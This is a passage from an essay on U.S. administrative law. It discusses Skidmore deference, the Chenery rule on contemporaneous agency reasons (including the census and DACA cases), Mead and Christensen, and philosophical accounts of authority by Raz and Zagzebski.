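Some of the history supports them. They report that neither the employees nor the government had asked the Court for deference, and Jackson cited no earlier decision to show that the Administrator's views deserved any. By their count, the Supreme Court applied *Skidmore* in five wage-and-hour disputes and one back-pay dispute before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. Employers did plan around the Division's advice. The War Department cleared its new shift system for firemen with the Division before introducing it, and according to Lemley, about 80 percent of some ninety ammunition plants eventually adopted it.

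The opinion is harder to reconcile with their account. Jackson did not mention the Act's penalties, and he described the bulletin as a practical guide for employees as well as employers. He did not ask whether anyone at Swift had read it or relied on it in arranging the night duty. He also reversed a judgment for Swift that the trial judge had based partly on the bulletin. A Court mainly concerned with protecting employers who followed official guidance would surely have wanted to know whether Swift had followed it. The comparison with the Treasury also shows that Jackson was not thinking only of wages.

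Reliance, too, explains only some of the factors. It explains consistency well and thoroughness fairly well, but it gives a court little reason to care whether the agency's reasoning is valid. An employer can rely on a badly argued bulletin as easily as on a well-argued one, as long as it is clear.

McGinnis and Pillari point out that reliance on the Division's guidance is a complete defence to liability, even if a court later finds the guidance wrong. But Congress created that defence in the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, so it cannot explain the Court's reasoning in 1944. If *Skidmore* had already given employers adequate protection, Congress would have had less reason to add the defence.

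Reliance was probably part of Jackson's concern, since employers are the ones most obviously harmed when the Administrator's standard differs from the courts'. The early citations also make it doubtful that Congress had *Skidmore* in mind as a general doctrine in 1946, but they do not show that judges of the time treated it only as a rule about reliance. In one of the early decisions that Jacobi and Mickel cite, from 1945, a federal appeals court said that an agency's interpretation was not binding but deserved "great weight", and that the judges felt "constrained to give it effect".

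## The rule that reasons must be given at the time of decision

In *Skidmore*, the Administrator's reasons mattered because they might persuade a judge who was free to disagree with him. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had considered a different kind of decision, one that Congress leaves to an agency's discretion and that a judge has no authority to make. It held that a court may uphold such a decision only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. If those grounds fail, the court must send the matter back to the agency, even if the agency's lawyers or the judge can think of a better argument for the decision.

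### The two Chenery decisions

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the reorganization of a holding company, the Federal Water Service Corporation. A 1935 statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission to decide whether the company's plan was "fair and equitable" and whether it would harm investors. Between 1937 and 1940, while successive plans were before the Commission, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The last plan would have converted these shares into more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. According to the dissent, the managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would then have a book value of about $1.16 million.

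The Commission accepted that the managers had bought their shares honestly, with full disclosure and at a fair price. It still refused to let them convert the shares as other holders could, and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. It reasoned that managers are fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to put others' interests before their own. It claimed that it was only applying principles that courts had already established.

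Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the Court's opinion, found that courts had established no such principle. They did not forbid officers and directors to buy their company's stock merely because of their positions. The Commission now made a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that its own long study of reorganizations justified a strict rule. Frankfurter agreed that the Commission could take such dangers into account. But the Commission had not done so in its order, and the Court could not make that judgment for it.

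Appeals courts review trial courts' reasons less strictly than agencies' reasons. An appeals court will affirm a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back for the same result would be wasteful. Frankfurter pointed out that it cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found. He compared a policy judgment the agency had never made to that missing finding. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts also regularly uphold federal statutes on grounds that Congress did not state, so the treatment of agencies is unusual.

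Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justices Reed and Murphy. He thought the Commission's grounds were already clear enough and doubted that making it "use more words" would make its purpose any clearer. Three days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) had asked Reed in a letter where the Commission had found that the managers profited by taking advantage of their position. The two sides disagreed more about how much unstated reasoning a court may read into an order than about the rule itself.

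The Commission then reconsidered without hearing new evidence, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, and in February 1945 it again denied the managers equal treatment. This time it explained its own view of the danger. Managers draft the reorganization plan and can amend it at any time. They also control the accounts and dividend policy, and may learn early what the Commission thinks. If they are also buying shares, they have a motive and an opportunity to encourage the public to sell cheaply. The Commission thought it would be practically impossible to prove afterwards that managers had not done this, so it denied them the profit without any evidence of misconduct.

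The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion. Frankfurter now dissented, as did Jackson, the author of *Skidmore*. Jackson complained that the Court was upholding the Commission because of its accumulated experience with a problem that, by the Court's own account, the Commission had never faced before. He said the decision made judicial review "a hopeless formality".

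He had a point. After four more years the managers were no better off, and the reasons in the new order were largely the ones the Commission had offered the Court before its first decision. But the commissioners had now adopted those reasons as their own. They had presented the first order's outcome as required by the courts' precedents, whereas now they took responsibility for a policy and explained it in enough detail for a court to compare it with the statute. The explanation also gave other managers some guidance, although the Commission declined to lay down a general rule and said that different treatment might be right in other cases. The two orders don't show whether the commissioners ever seriously considered changing the result.

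### Late, incomplete and contrived reasons

An agency sometimes gives no reasons. In 1968 and 1969 the Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden him to fund a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he did not explain why he thought there was none. When citizens and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that it was supportable.

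In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as post hoc rationalizations, meaning reasons supplied after a decision that were not the official's actual reasons for making it. The Court had already refused to accept such reasons from lawyers on appeal in an earlier case about the National Labor Relations Board. It told the trial court to review the decision on the full record that was before the Secretary of Transportation when he made it, and to ask whether he had considered the relevant factors and whether he had made a clear error of judgment.

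The record might not reveal what the Secretary had thought, because no statute required him to write formal findings. If so, the trial judge could question the officials involved, which courts usually avoid, or the Secretary could prepare findings at that point. The Court therefore allowed some late explanation of an earlier decision, but it warned that such findings would be partly post hoc and that the judge must view them critically.

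An agency can also state its reason promptly and still lose because the reason does not cover everything it did. This happened in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), whose facts the Court retold in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020). The federal traffic safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It later dropped the whole requirement because it decided that the automatic belts would not protect people effectively. That reason supported a decision to stop accepting the belts, but not to give up airbags, which the agency itself had judged effective. An agency that abandons a policy must therefore consider the alternatives within that policy and give reasons that support the whole change. All the justices agreed about the airbags, but Justice William Rehnquist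 added in *State Farm* that the agency could keep to its decision if it found a rational explanation.

A 2019 case differed from these because the agency's stated reason was shown to be a pretence. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for that Act. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to voting rights.

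The Court held that Ross could permissibly decide that the question was worth the risk of a lower response rate (Faegre Drinker, 2019). But it sent the decision back because he had contrived a reason to justify a choice he had made on other grounds. In the passage that LexisNexis (2019) quotes, the Court said that agencies typically have both stated and unstated reasons, but here the only stated reason seemed to be false. A stated reason must therefore be one on which the official really acted, though it need not be the only one.

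This test is hard to apply because a contrived reason can look exactly like a genuine one unless challengers can get evidence from the government. The Court had an unusually extensive record because the trial judge had allowed the challengers to demand government documents and testimony. Courthouse News quotes the Court as saying that sending the case back was justified "in these unusual circumstances", which suggests that the justices did not want judges to search for hidden motives in every case.

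*Regents* concerned reasons that an agency added after it had begun to lose in court. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let certain immigrants who had come to the country as children and had no legal status apply for two years' protection from deportation and for permission to work. In September 2017 the Acting Secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. A trial judge in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department ninety days to produce a fuller one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memorandum that left Duke's decision in place. Nielsen repeated that DACA was unlawful. She added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as a preference for leaving such relief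 to Congress.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency in this position can either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedures that a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court refused to consider reasons Duke had not given. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons applies to lawyers, not to the agency's own officials. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

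Duke's own explanation then failed for the same reason as the one in *State Farm*. The Attorney General's objection concerned work permits and other benefits, and gave Duke no reason to end the protection from deportation as well. She also failed to consider how far people relied on the programme.

### Accountability and delay

The majority in *Regents* gave several justifications for being so strict. If an agency announces its reasons when it acts, the public can respond to them in time. Reasons given then are also less likely to have been invented for a lawsuit, and the parties and judges do not have to deal with new ones at each stage of the case.

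The rule may also make officials decide more carefully. A Secretary who must explain in writing why no other highway route is prudent may discover one that is. This is plausible, but none of these decisions contains evidence of how often it happens, and an official can just as well choose the route first and write the explanation afterwards.

Reasons given at the time of decision are also some evidence that the right person decided. The challengers in *Overton Park* alleged that the Secretary had merely relied on the judgment of the Memphis City Council, although Congress had given the decision to him. If he had signed an explanation when he decided, it would have committed him to a position that others could question, which an affidavit drafted during the lawsuit cannot do. The explanation still would not have proved that he thought the matter through.

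Critics object that the rule causes delay while agencies learn to write better reasons for the same result. In *Regents*, the government and Kavanaugh protested that a new decision would be "an idle and useless formality". The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission* quotes the dissent of Justice Samuel Alito, who complained that the courts had prevented the end of DACA "during an entire Presidential term" without ever holding that the government lacked the power to end it.

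The department caused part of that delay itself. If Nielsen had issued a new decision in June 2018, the courts would have had to consider her policy reasons. But the critics are right that a procedural defeat can decide the substance when time is short. SCOTUSblog reported that the government had told the Court it needed to finalize the census form by the end of June 2019. The ruling came on 27 June. The Intercept (2019) reported testimony that the Census Bureau could perhaps wait until 31 October if it had extraordinary resources.

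A finding that a reason was contrived also makes the next reason harder to believe. Shortly before the census ruling, the files of a Mr. Hofeller, who had died the previous August, came to light. They included an unpublished 2015 analysis in which he concluded that a citizenship question would help Republicans draw electoral districts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case* quotes the law professor Jennifer Nou, who doubted whether the department could find a convincing new reason given that evidence. The Commission in *Chenery* did not have this problem, since nobody had accused it of hiding its motives.

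The critics' description fits *Chenery* well. It fits the census and DACA cases less well, because in those cases the threat to the agency's plan was running out of time. In any case, a few famous Supreme Court cases are a poor guide to how often agencies change their minds after a court sends a decision back.

### Genuine reasons and convincing reasons

A reason is genuine if the official acted on it, and convincing if it supports the conclusion well. The Commission's first reason in *Chenery* was genuine, as far as anyone knew, but it rested on a mistake about the law. Ross's reason might have been good enough to support the census question if he had acted on it.

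Under *Chenery*, a court looks for the agency's genuine reason and requires only that it be lawful and rational. Murphy upheld the Commission's second order "whether we agree or disagree with the result". Under *Skidmore*, however, the judge asks whether the agency's reason is convincing and, if it isn't, adopts a different reading and decides the case. A judge who finds a defect under *Chenery* has to return the decision to the agency instead.

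An argument that cannot save an agency's order under *Chenery* can therefore still carry weight under *Skidmore*. The Administrator set out his answer for Swift's firemen in a brief to the Supreme Court. If he had issued an order against Swift on other grounds, *Chenery* would have prevented the Court from upholding it based on a new argument in the brief. But he had issued no order, so the Court could take guidance from the brief as it could from any other helpful source. How much weight a reading deserves when it first appears in a brief later became a disputed question.

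Whether a reason is genuine still matters under *Skidmore*, though less directly. A judge can assess the Administrator's argument for treating the firemen's sleep and their evenings differently without knowing why he made it. But the judge also gives weight to the agency's experience and careful study, and mostly has to take these on trust. Suppose the Administrator had picked his answer to please an ally and looked for arguments afterwards. The arguments would be just as good, but his experience would no longer be a reason to believe his answer, because he hadn't used it to reach that answer.

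### Questions of law

It is less clear how far *Chenery* limits a court that must decide for itself what a statute means, as courts must since *Loper Bright*. Frankfurter confined his explanation of the rule to judgments "which the agency alone is authorized to make". The meaning of a statute is not such a judgment if the court has the final word on it. This suggests that a judge may interpret the statute using arguments the agency never considered. A private lawsuit like the one over McKesson's faxes may involve no agency decision for the court to uphold or send back.

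The rule is harder to apply when an agency's order rests on a legal mistake. Frankfurter wrote that an order based on a question of law "may not stand if the agency has misconceived the law", but his reasons for the rule suggest an exception. Suppose an agency refuses a permit because it misreads one section of a statute, but another section plainly forbids the permit. The agency has no choice left to make, so sending the case back would be as wasteful as returning a correct judgment to a trial court. If the other section only allows the agency to refuse, the court should send the case back, because the agency has never decided whether to use that power.

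Duke's decision on DACA was more like the second case. Even if the Attorney General was right that the benefits were unlawful, Duke could have kept the protection from deportation, and she gave no sign that she had considered this. The Court did not decide whether he was right. A statute made the Attorney General's legal conclusions binding on Duke, and the challengers had not addressed how that affected their case.

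In his 1947 dissent, Jackson separated discretion from law in much the same way. He wrote that an agency's experience is a "persuasive reason for deference" when the agency exercises discretion within the law, but that courts must determine what the law allows.

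## Opinion letters, guidance and legal briefs in the Chevron years

In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the *Skidmore* factors and gave little weight to a guideline from an agency that had changed its position. General Electric paid 60 percent of normal weekly earnings, for up to 26 weeks, to employees who were too ill or injured to work, but it paid nothing for absences due to pregnancy. Female employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. They relied on a 1972 guideline from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which administers Title VII. The guideline required employers to treat disabilities caused by pregnancy like any other temporary disability.

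Congress had not given the EEOC power to make binding rules about what counts as discrimination. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, therefore judged the guideline by *Skidmore* and found it did not earn "high marks". He complained that it came eight years after the statute. More importantly, it contradicted the agency's earlier position. In October 1966 the EEOC's General Counsel had written in an opinion letter that a company could leave pregnancy out of its long-term salary plan. A few weeks later, the agency wrote in another letter that a benefit plan "may simply exclude maternity as a covered risk".

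Rehnquist's complaint about the eight-year delay in effect added the old canon of contemporaneous construction to Justice Jackson's factors. He also pointed to a conflicting regulation from the Wage and Hour Administrator, whose office had issued the bulletin in *Skidmore*. That regulation, issued under the Equal Pay Act, let benefits differ between the sexes as long as the employer contributed equally for both. Congress had tied Title VII to that Act, so a judge who simply deferred to the agencies would have had to follow two conflicting interpretations. Rehnquist preferred the agency that had kept to its view, and General Electric won.

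Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the eight years were to the EEOC's credit. In 1965 the agency had admitted that it needed to study sex discrimination before it could define it. It then decided individual complaints, took part in studies with a presidential advisory council on the status of women, and reviewed its maternity decisions before issuing the guideline. He said the agency wrote the 1966 letters while it was still deliberating and did not want to impose costs on employers too soon. He called it a "bitter irony" that the Court held this care against the agency.

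Rehnquist and Brennan disagreed about what kind of question the EEOC had been answering. Rehnquist thought the question was what Congress meant by "discriminate" in 1964, which years of research on working women could not reveal. He pointed out that the agency did not claim to have found new evidence of what Congress intended. On his view, its change of position after long study looks like a retreat from the evidence. Brennan thought the question was a "complex economic and social inquiry" that Congress had left to the agency, so the research was what a court should want to see, and a change of position that followed it looks like progress.

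It is still odd that two letters weakened a guideline so much. The General Counsel reasoned briefly that pregnancy was unique to women and that most women employees could more or less expect it at some point in their working lives. If the Court had applied the Skidmore factors to the letters themselves, they would not have rated well for thoroughness.

### How Skidmore survived Chevron

*Skidmore* had no strong rival when the Court decided *Gilbert*. Jacobi and Mickel count more than a dozen Supreme Court cases between 1947 and 1984 that considered *Skidmore*, and in nearly half of them the Court gave the agency's view some weight. After *Chevron*, it was unclear whether the standard still had any use. *Remarks by the Honorable Antonin Scalia for the 25th Anniversary of Chevron* (Scalia 2014), the text of a 2009 talk, describes *Chevron* as a blanket presumption that Congress meant the agency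 to have discretion over the meaning of an ambiguous statute. If this presumption covers every document an agency issues, *Skidmore* is almost useless, because neither of *Chevron*'s two steps requires a judge to weigh anything.

The Supreme Court continued to cite *Skidmore* after *Chevron*. Jacobi and Mickel's examples include a 1999 decision that treated an agency's interpretation with respect and a 1991 decision in which the EEOC's interpretation did not carry enough weight to prevail. But the lower courts did not know when *Chevron* applied or whether it had replaced *Skidmore*.

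Two decisions settled that *Skidmore* was still law. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Supreme Court held that opinion letters, policy statements, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines lack the force of law, so they do not qualify for Chevron deference and deserve respect only as far as they persuade. A year later, in *United States v. Mead Corp.*, the Court held more generally that Chevron deference applied if Congress had authorised the agency to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that authority in adopting its reading. The customs ruling in *Mead* failed this test, but the Court wrote, in a passage quoted by the Fed Circuit Blog, that it could still "claim respect according to its persuasiveness". Eight justices were in the majority and only Justice Scalia dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Mead Corporation*.

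### Opinion letters and tariff rulings

The letter in *Christensen* concerned time off for deputy sheriffs. The Fair Labor Standards Act lets state and local governments compensate employees for overtime with paid time off instead of cash, but under certain circumstances they must pay for time that employees do not use. Harris County feared a large bill, so it required its employees to schedule time off. The deputies sued, supported by an opinion letter in which the Department of Labor took the view that an employer could do this only if the employees had agreed to it in advance. According to DeLong's article on the case in the magazine *Regulation*, the acting administrator of a subdivision of the department wrote the letter.

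The deputies lost by six votes to three. The Act requires an employer to let employees use their accrued time when they ask, unless this would unduly disrupt its work. The deputies argued that the time could be used only in this way. The Court thought the provision only protected employees from having their requests refused, and that the Act did not address whether an employer could make them take time off. The Act also let an employer shorten employees' hours and pay them cash for accrued time, and the county was simply doing both at once. The department's letter failed because the majority found a better reading of the statute. The Court's official summary of the decision mentions no delay or change of position by the department.

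Scalia agreed with the result but not with the use of *Skidmore*. He thought the department's position, set out in both the letter and a brief to the Court, was an authoritative view that qualified for Chevron deference. Even under that stronger form of deference, he rejected the department's reading. In his dissent in *Christensen v. Harris County*, Breyer (2000) said that Scalia might well be right about Chevron deference, but he did not object to the majority's citing *Skidmore*.

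Such a defeat did not have to be final. Under a 2005 decision that Scalia described in his talk, an agency could adopt a reading that a court had rejected, unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. While *Chevron* lasted, an agency with the necessary power could therefore lose in court with a letter, put the same reading through public comment, and return with a regulation that judges had to accept if it was reasonable. Delay was thus part of the disadvantage of acting informally.

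In *Mead*, the Customs Service had ruled that imported day planners were bound diaries, subject to a 4 percent duty. The Mead Corporation said they belonged in a duty-free residual category. According to the Federalist Society, Customs had let the planners in free of duty until its headquarters issued the ruling. Jacobi and Mickel note that such rulings are often informal and that any of 46 port offices can typically issue them. The Supreme Court nevertheless thought there was room for a claim under *Skidmore*, because the tariff scheme was highly detailed and Customs had specialised experience of it. It sent the case back to the federal appeals court, which had given the ruling no deference.

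Customs had a fairly good case under the *Skidmore* factors. Its first ruling, in January 1993, gave little explanation, but Customs issued a fuller one in October 1994 after Mead protested. *United States v. Mead*, the Justice Department's request for Supreme Court review, called this a detailed response and pointed out that Customs had addressed the question in several other rulings. Rader (2002), in *The Mead Corporation v. United States*, the appeals court's second opinion, acknowledged the agency's expertise and its consistency since 1993, but Customs still lost.

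Customs lost because the judges did not accept its definitions. It had relied on three older court decisions to define a diary as, roughly, a book suitable for daily notes. Two of them came from earlier tariff schedules that only had to separate diaries from other blank books. The current schedule also separated diaries from "similar articles", so it needed a narrower definition. Rader concluded from dictionaries that a diary is a record of past events with room for some detail. Mead's planners did not fit that definition, since they gave most hours of the day only two blank lines, under the heading "Appointments". They were also not "bound", because their pages sat in a ring binder, and in the book trade a binding is permanent. If any fastening counted, as Customs thought, it was hard to see what an unbound diary would be.

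The appeals court had reached the same two conclusions in 1999, before the Supreme Court told it to consider *Skidmore*. Rader's second opinion answers the agency's reasoning carefully, but the agency's expertise and consistency did not change the result on either point. The court was also generous in crediting Customs with consistency. If Customs had really admitted the planners duty-free before its ruling, its position had been consistent only since that change, and the Supreme Court had made no such allowance for the EEOC in *Gilbert*.

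### Scalia's objection that the standard is too vague

In his *Mead* dissent, Scalia predicted "enormous, and almost uniformly bad" consequences from the decision (quoted in Jordan, *United States v. Mead*, 2001). He objected that the Court had replaced a clear rule with "th'ol' totality of the circumstances test". By 2009 he was calling this "no test at all" and offering evidence from the appeals courts.

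One of Scalia's examples was a policy statement that the Department of Housing and Urban Development published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, without the usual public comment. Two appeals courts gave it Chevron deference. A third refused because the department had not consulted the public and had discussed the contested points only perfunctorily. In another pair of cases, about the bargaining rights of employees at the Department of Veterans Affairs, one court gave Chevron deference to a decision by the Secretary because the statute empowered him to "decide" such disputes. Another court treated the same type of decision as an opinion letter. Other judges avoided the problem by finding that the agency would win under either standard, but Scalia pointed out that lawyers cannot count on this and still have to argue about the level of deference.

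Most of this evidence is about where *Chevron* stops and *Skidmore* begins, and it does not show that judges are unable to apply *Skidmore*. A court could remove much of the confusion by giving *Skidmore* weight to everything that has not been through public comment or a formal hearing. That would not have satisfied Scalia. Lipton (2010), in *Accountability, Deference, and the Skidmore Doctrine*, reports that he also called *Skidmore* deference itself "indeterminate" and thought it absurd to speak of degrees of deference.

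Lipton replies that judges already do something very similar without much trouble. A federal appeals court gives some weight to decisions by appeals courts in other regions, even though they aren't binding, because another legitimate public body has considered the question. It often does this without repeating the other court's reasoning. Lipton proposes that courts treat informal agency readings as this kind of persuasive precedent. He thinks agencies have earned this treatment because they answer to Congress, the White House, the press and the people they regulate, even when they act informally.

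Judges regularly practise partial deference, as when a court in New York gives some weight to a decision from California. This practice is a good answer to the claim that partial deference is impossible. It answers the complaint about vagueness less well, because nobody can say in advance how much weight the New York court will give the decision, which a lawyer would want to know when advising a client.

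Scalia's own argument for a simple rule suggests a better reply. He thought that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it usually has not considered the matter, so its supposed intention to let the agency decide is a fiction. A flexible test for that intention can't be more accurate than a crude one, because there is no real intention to find. He concluded that "if there is no right answer we might as well have a clear answer". This is quite persuasive as an argument about when *Chevron* should apply. Under *Skidmore*, however, courts consider whether the agency's reading is likely to be right, not whether Congress gave the agency the power to choose. Careful study and sound argument are evidence that a reading is right, so a flexible standard can improve accuracy, which may justify a loss of predictability.

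The loss is still real. In *Gilbert*, Rehnquist and Brennan applied much the same considerations to the same eight years, but Rehnquist saw delay and Brennan saw thoroughness. A lower court could not have used Jackson's list to decide which of them to follow.

### Guidelines and policy statements

The EEOC lost in *Gilbert*, but the following year the Court gave Skidmore weight to an agency guideline in *Nashville Gas Co. v. Satty*, another pregnancy case, according to Jacobi and Mickel. In 1978 the Court compared two interpretations and found one more persuasive. Using the factors this way is sensible when two agencies disagree, as the EEOC and the Wage and Hour Administrator had in *Gilbert*, because a rule that courts must simply obey agencies would not settle which one to follow.

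A court could also reject a guideline without weighing the *Skidmore* factors. In *Ansonia Board of Education v. Philbrook* (1986), the Court refused to apply *Skidmore* to a guideline because it was "simply inconsistent with the plain meaning of the statute". Nineteenth-century courts had set the same limit on early and long-standing readings.

Agencies take a particular risk when they leave their reasons out of this kind of document. The housing department's policy statement was public and came from an agency with relevant expertise, but the court that refused it Chevron deference complained that the department had not explained the factors behind its interpretation. Jacobi and Mickel cite a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court gave no weight to a Securities and Exchange Commission interpretation that, in the Court's view, lacked reasoning and frustrated the statute's policy. An agency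 can fix missing reasoning, as Customs did when it replaced its thinly reasoned 1993 ruling. It can do little about a reading that is late or contradicts an earlier one, except explain why it changed.

### Briefs and positions taken in court

A brief looks less trustworthy than a manual because government lawyers write it to win a case. Jacobi and Mickel call the agency's interpretation in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980) "litigation-inspired". The Supreme Court did not give it enough weight to prevail, partly because it was neither long-standing nor contemporaneous with the statute. The worry that an agency will invent reasons to use in a lawsuit is close to the one behind *Chenery*.

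The Court was much more receptive to agency views in *Kasten v. Saint-Gobain* (2011), which concerned the Fair Labor Standards Act's ban on retaliating against employees who complain. Josh Blackman's blog reprints the passages on deference. The employee argued that the Department of Labor and the EEOC had held for almost half a century, in lawsuits and enforcement actions, that the ban protects complaints made inside a company. Breyer, now writing for the majority, found the agencies' views reasonable and said they added force to the Court's conclusion. He thought their long history suggested "careful consideration" rather than post hoc rationalization.

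Scalia dissented and found the agencies' views unpersuasive. He complained that the majority had given those views "a degree of weight" without saying how much. In a footnote that Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, he called Skidmore deference incoherent, because a judge persuaded by an agency is agreeing with it, not deferring to it.

| Case | Document or position | What mainly decided its weight | Did the agency's reading prevail? |
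|---|---|---|---|
| *Gilbert* (1976) | EEOC guideline of 1972 | Contradicted letters of 1966 and came eight years after the statute | No |
| *GTE Sylvania* (1980) | Interpretation inspired by litigation | Neither long-standing nor contemporaneous | No |
| *Philbrook* (1986) | Agency guideline | Conflicted with the plain meaning of the statute | No |
| *Christensen* (2000) | Department of Labor opinion letter, supported by a brief | The Court found a better reading of the text | No |
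| *Mead* (2001), decided on return to the appeals court in 2002 | Customs ruling of 1994 | Weak definitions, despite expertise and consistency | No |
| *Kasten* (2011) | Views of two agencies, long held in lawsuits and enforcement | Age, taken as a sign of careful thought | Yes |

This series of defeats is not typical. *In Search of the Modern Skidmore Standard* (Hickman and Krueger, 2007) found that agencies won more than 60 percent of the time when appeals courts applied the Skidmore standard.

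*Kasten* suggests that a position taken in court can earn weight that a published guideline cannot. The EEOC won there with a view it had defended in litigation, but lost in *Gilbert* with a guideline it had worked on for years. The outcomes differed because of each view's history. When a brief repeats what an agency has said for decades, a judge has little reason to suspect that the lawyers made it up for the case. The Administrator's brief in *Skidmore* had a similar advantage because it followed his earlier bulletin. A guideline that reverses an earlier position lacks this advantage, however formal it is. A brief also does not automatically strengthen a letter, as the Department of Labor found in *Christensen*.

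The cases are harder to reconcile on how much weight an agency's view gains with age. In *Kasten*, the age of the agencies' views was evidence of careful thought. But in 1981, according to Jacobi and Mickel, the Court gave no weight to a long-standing interpretation, and in *Mead* Customs gained nothing from its consistency. The best explanation may be that age helps an agency mainly when the judge already agrees with it. The agencies' views in *Kasten* added force to a conclusion the Court also reached from other sources. Rehnquist thought the "plain meaning" of Title VII supported General Electric, so he might have rejected the EEOC's guideline even if the agency had issued it in 1964 and never changed it.

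## Preemptive and persuasive authority in philosophy

In his *Kasten* footnote, Justice Scalia distinguished agreeing with an agency from deferring to it. Philosophers have long made much the same distinction between accepting a conclusion because of the reasons for it and accepting it because of who announced it. It is disputed whether anyone can follow a source in both ways at once.

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, wrote of content-independent reasons, which get their force from the source of a directive rather than from what it requires. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, contrasts these with his reason for eating spinach, which is that it is good for him. If it were not, he would no longer have that reason. A parent who says "Because I said so" gives a child a content-independent reason, which would be just as strong if the parent had told the child to do homework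 instead of tidying a bedroom.

Courts routinely give each other such reasons. In 1916 Judge Cardozo held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that a manufacturer could be liable to consumers it had no contract with, because he thought this was the best rule. A judge in a lower New York court then had to apply the rule because Cardozo had laid it down, even if she thought it was a bad one.

A content-independent reason need not be conclusive. Schauer compares it to the obligation to keep a lunch appointment, which still exists when a sick relative's needs outweigh it. So the fact that an agency holds a reading might give a judge some reason to adopt it, which the judge could weigh against opposing arguments. Joseph Raz, whose account of authority is probably the most influential, thought authority works differently.

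### Raz and the arbitrator

Raz gives the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. Suppose that a builder has billed a client $10,000 for a roof, and the client wants $3,000 off because it leaks. Under Raz's dependence thesis, the arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to the two of them, such as the terms of the contract and the state of the roof. Under the normal justification thesis, they should accept the arbitrator's authority to the extent that they are more likely to do what those reasons require by following the decision than by following their own judgment. Under the preemption thesis, the decision then replaces their own judgment about what the client should pay, so the client may not treat it as one more consideration alongside the leak and the contract.

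An authority can meet the second condition without knowing more than the people who obey it. A legislator who decides which side of the road everyone must drive on may have no special knowledge of roads, but drivers still do much better by obeying than by choosing a side for themselves.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls this the service conception of authority. He acknowledges that many readers found it implausible, and he modifies parts of it while defending it against some critics. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, denies that the law even claims authority of this kind.

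Raz thought that weighing a directive alongside the reasons behind it counts those reasons twice. Suppose an arbitrator inspects a roof, accepts the client's figure of $3,000 for a leak, and awards the builder the remaining $7,000. If the client then takes another $3,000 off the award for the leak, he pays $4,000 and has deducted twice for the same leak.

This argument only rules out the client's counting again what the arbitrator has already counted. It does not rule out his raising a broken gutter that the arbitrator never heard about, or settle what he should do if he thinks the arbitrator set too low a figure for the leak. On Raz's account he should still pay the $7,000, because people who reopen a decision whenever they disagree with it gain nothing by going to arbitration. But he can pay and still believe that the award was too generous to the builder, since only the dispute about money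 has to end.

### Experts and beliefs

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended preemption to beliefs. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes her view and argues against it. Zagzebski holds that a person who recognises someone as an authority on a subject should let the authority "stand in" for her and adopt the authority's belief without deliberating. She still has her own reasons but does not weigh them, just as a driver who stops at a red light knows that she is in a hurry but does not weigh her hurry against the law. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the person conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely than working it out herself to lead her to the truth, or to a belief that will survive her own careful reflection.

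The main argument for this view comes from Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an expert makes fewer mistakes than a layperson on a range of questions. The layperson makes up her own mind, then gives the expert's answer some extra weight. When that weight changes her answer, she adopts the expert's and errs only as often as the expert does, but otherwise she keeps her own and errs as often as before. She would make fewer mistakes by adopting the expert's answer every time. In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè places Raz's account among theories that recommend an imperfect way of deciding because it produces the best results in the long run.

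Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which rats did better than people. If a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, rats always pick green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to match the frequency of the flashes, picking green 75 percent of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the next flash, they are right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

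Lackey replies that even if one should always follow the expert, this does not require preemption. A person could weigh all her reasons and give the expert's opinion so much weight that it always outweighed the others. She also thinks people could do better than the rats by following the expert except when they know the expert is wrong or when what the expert says is highly doubtful.

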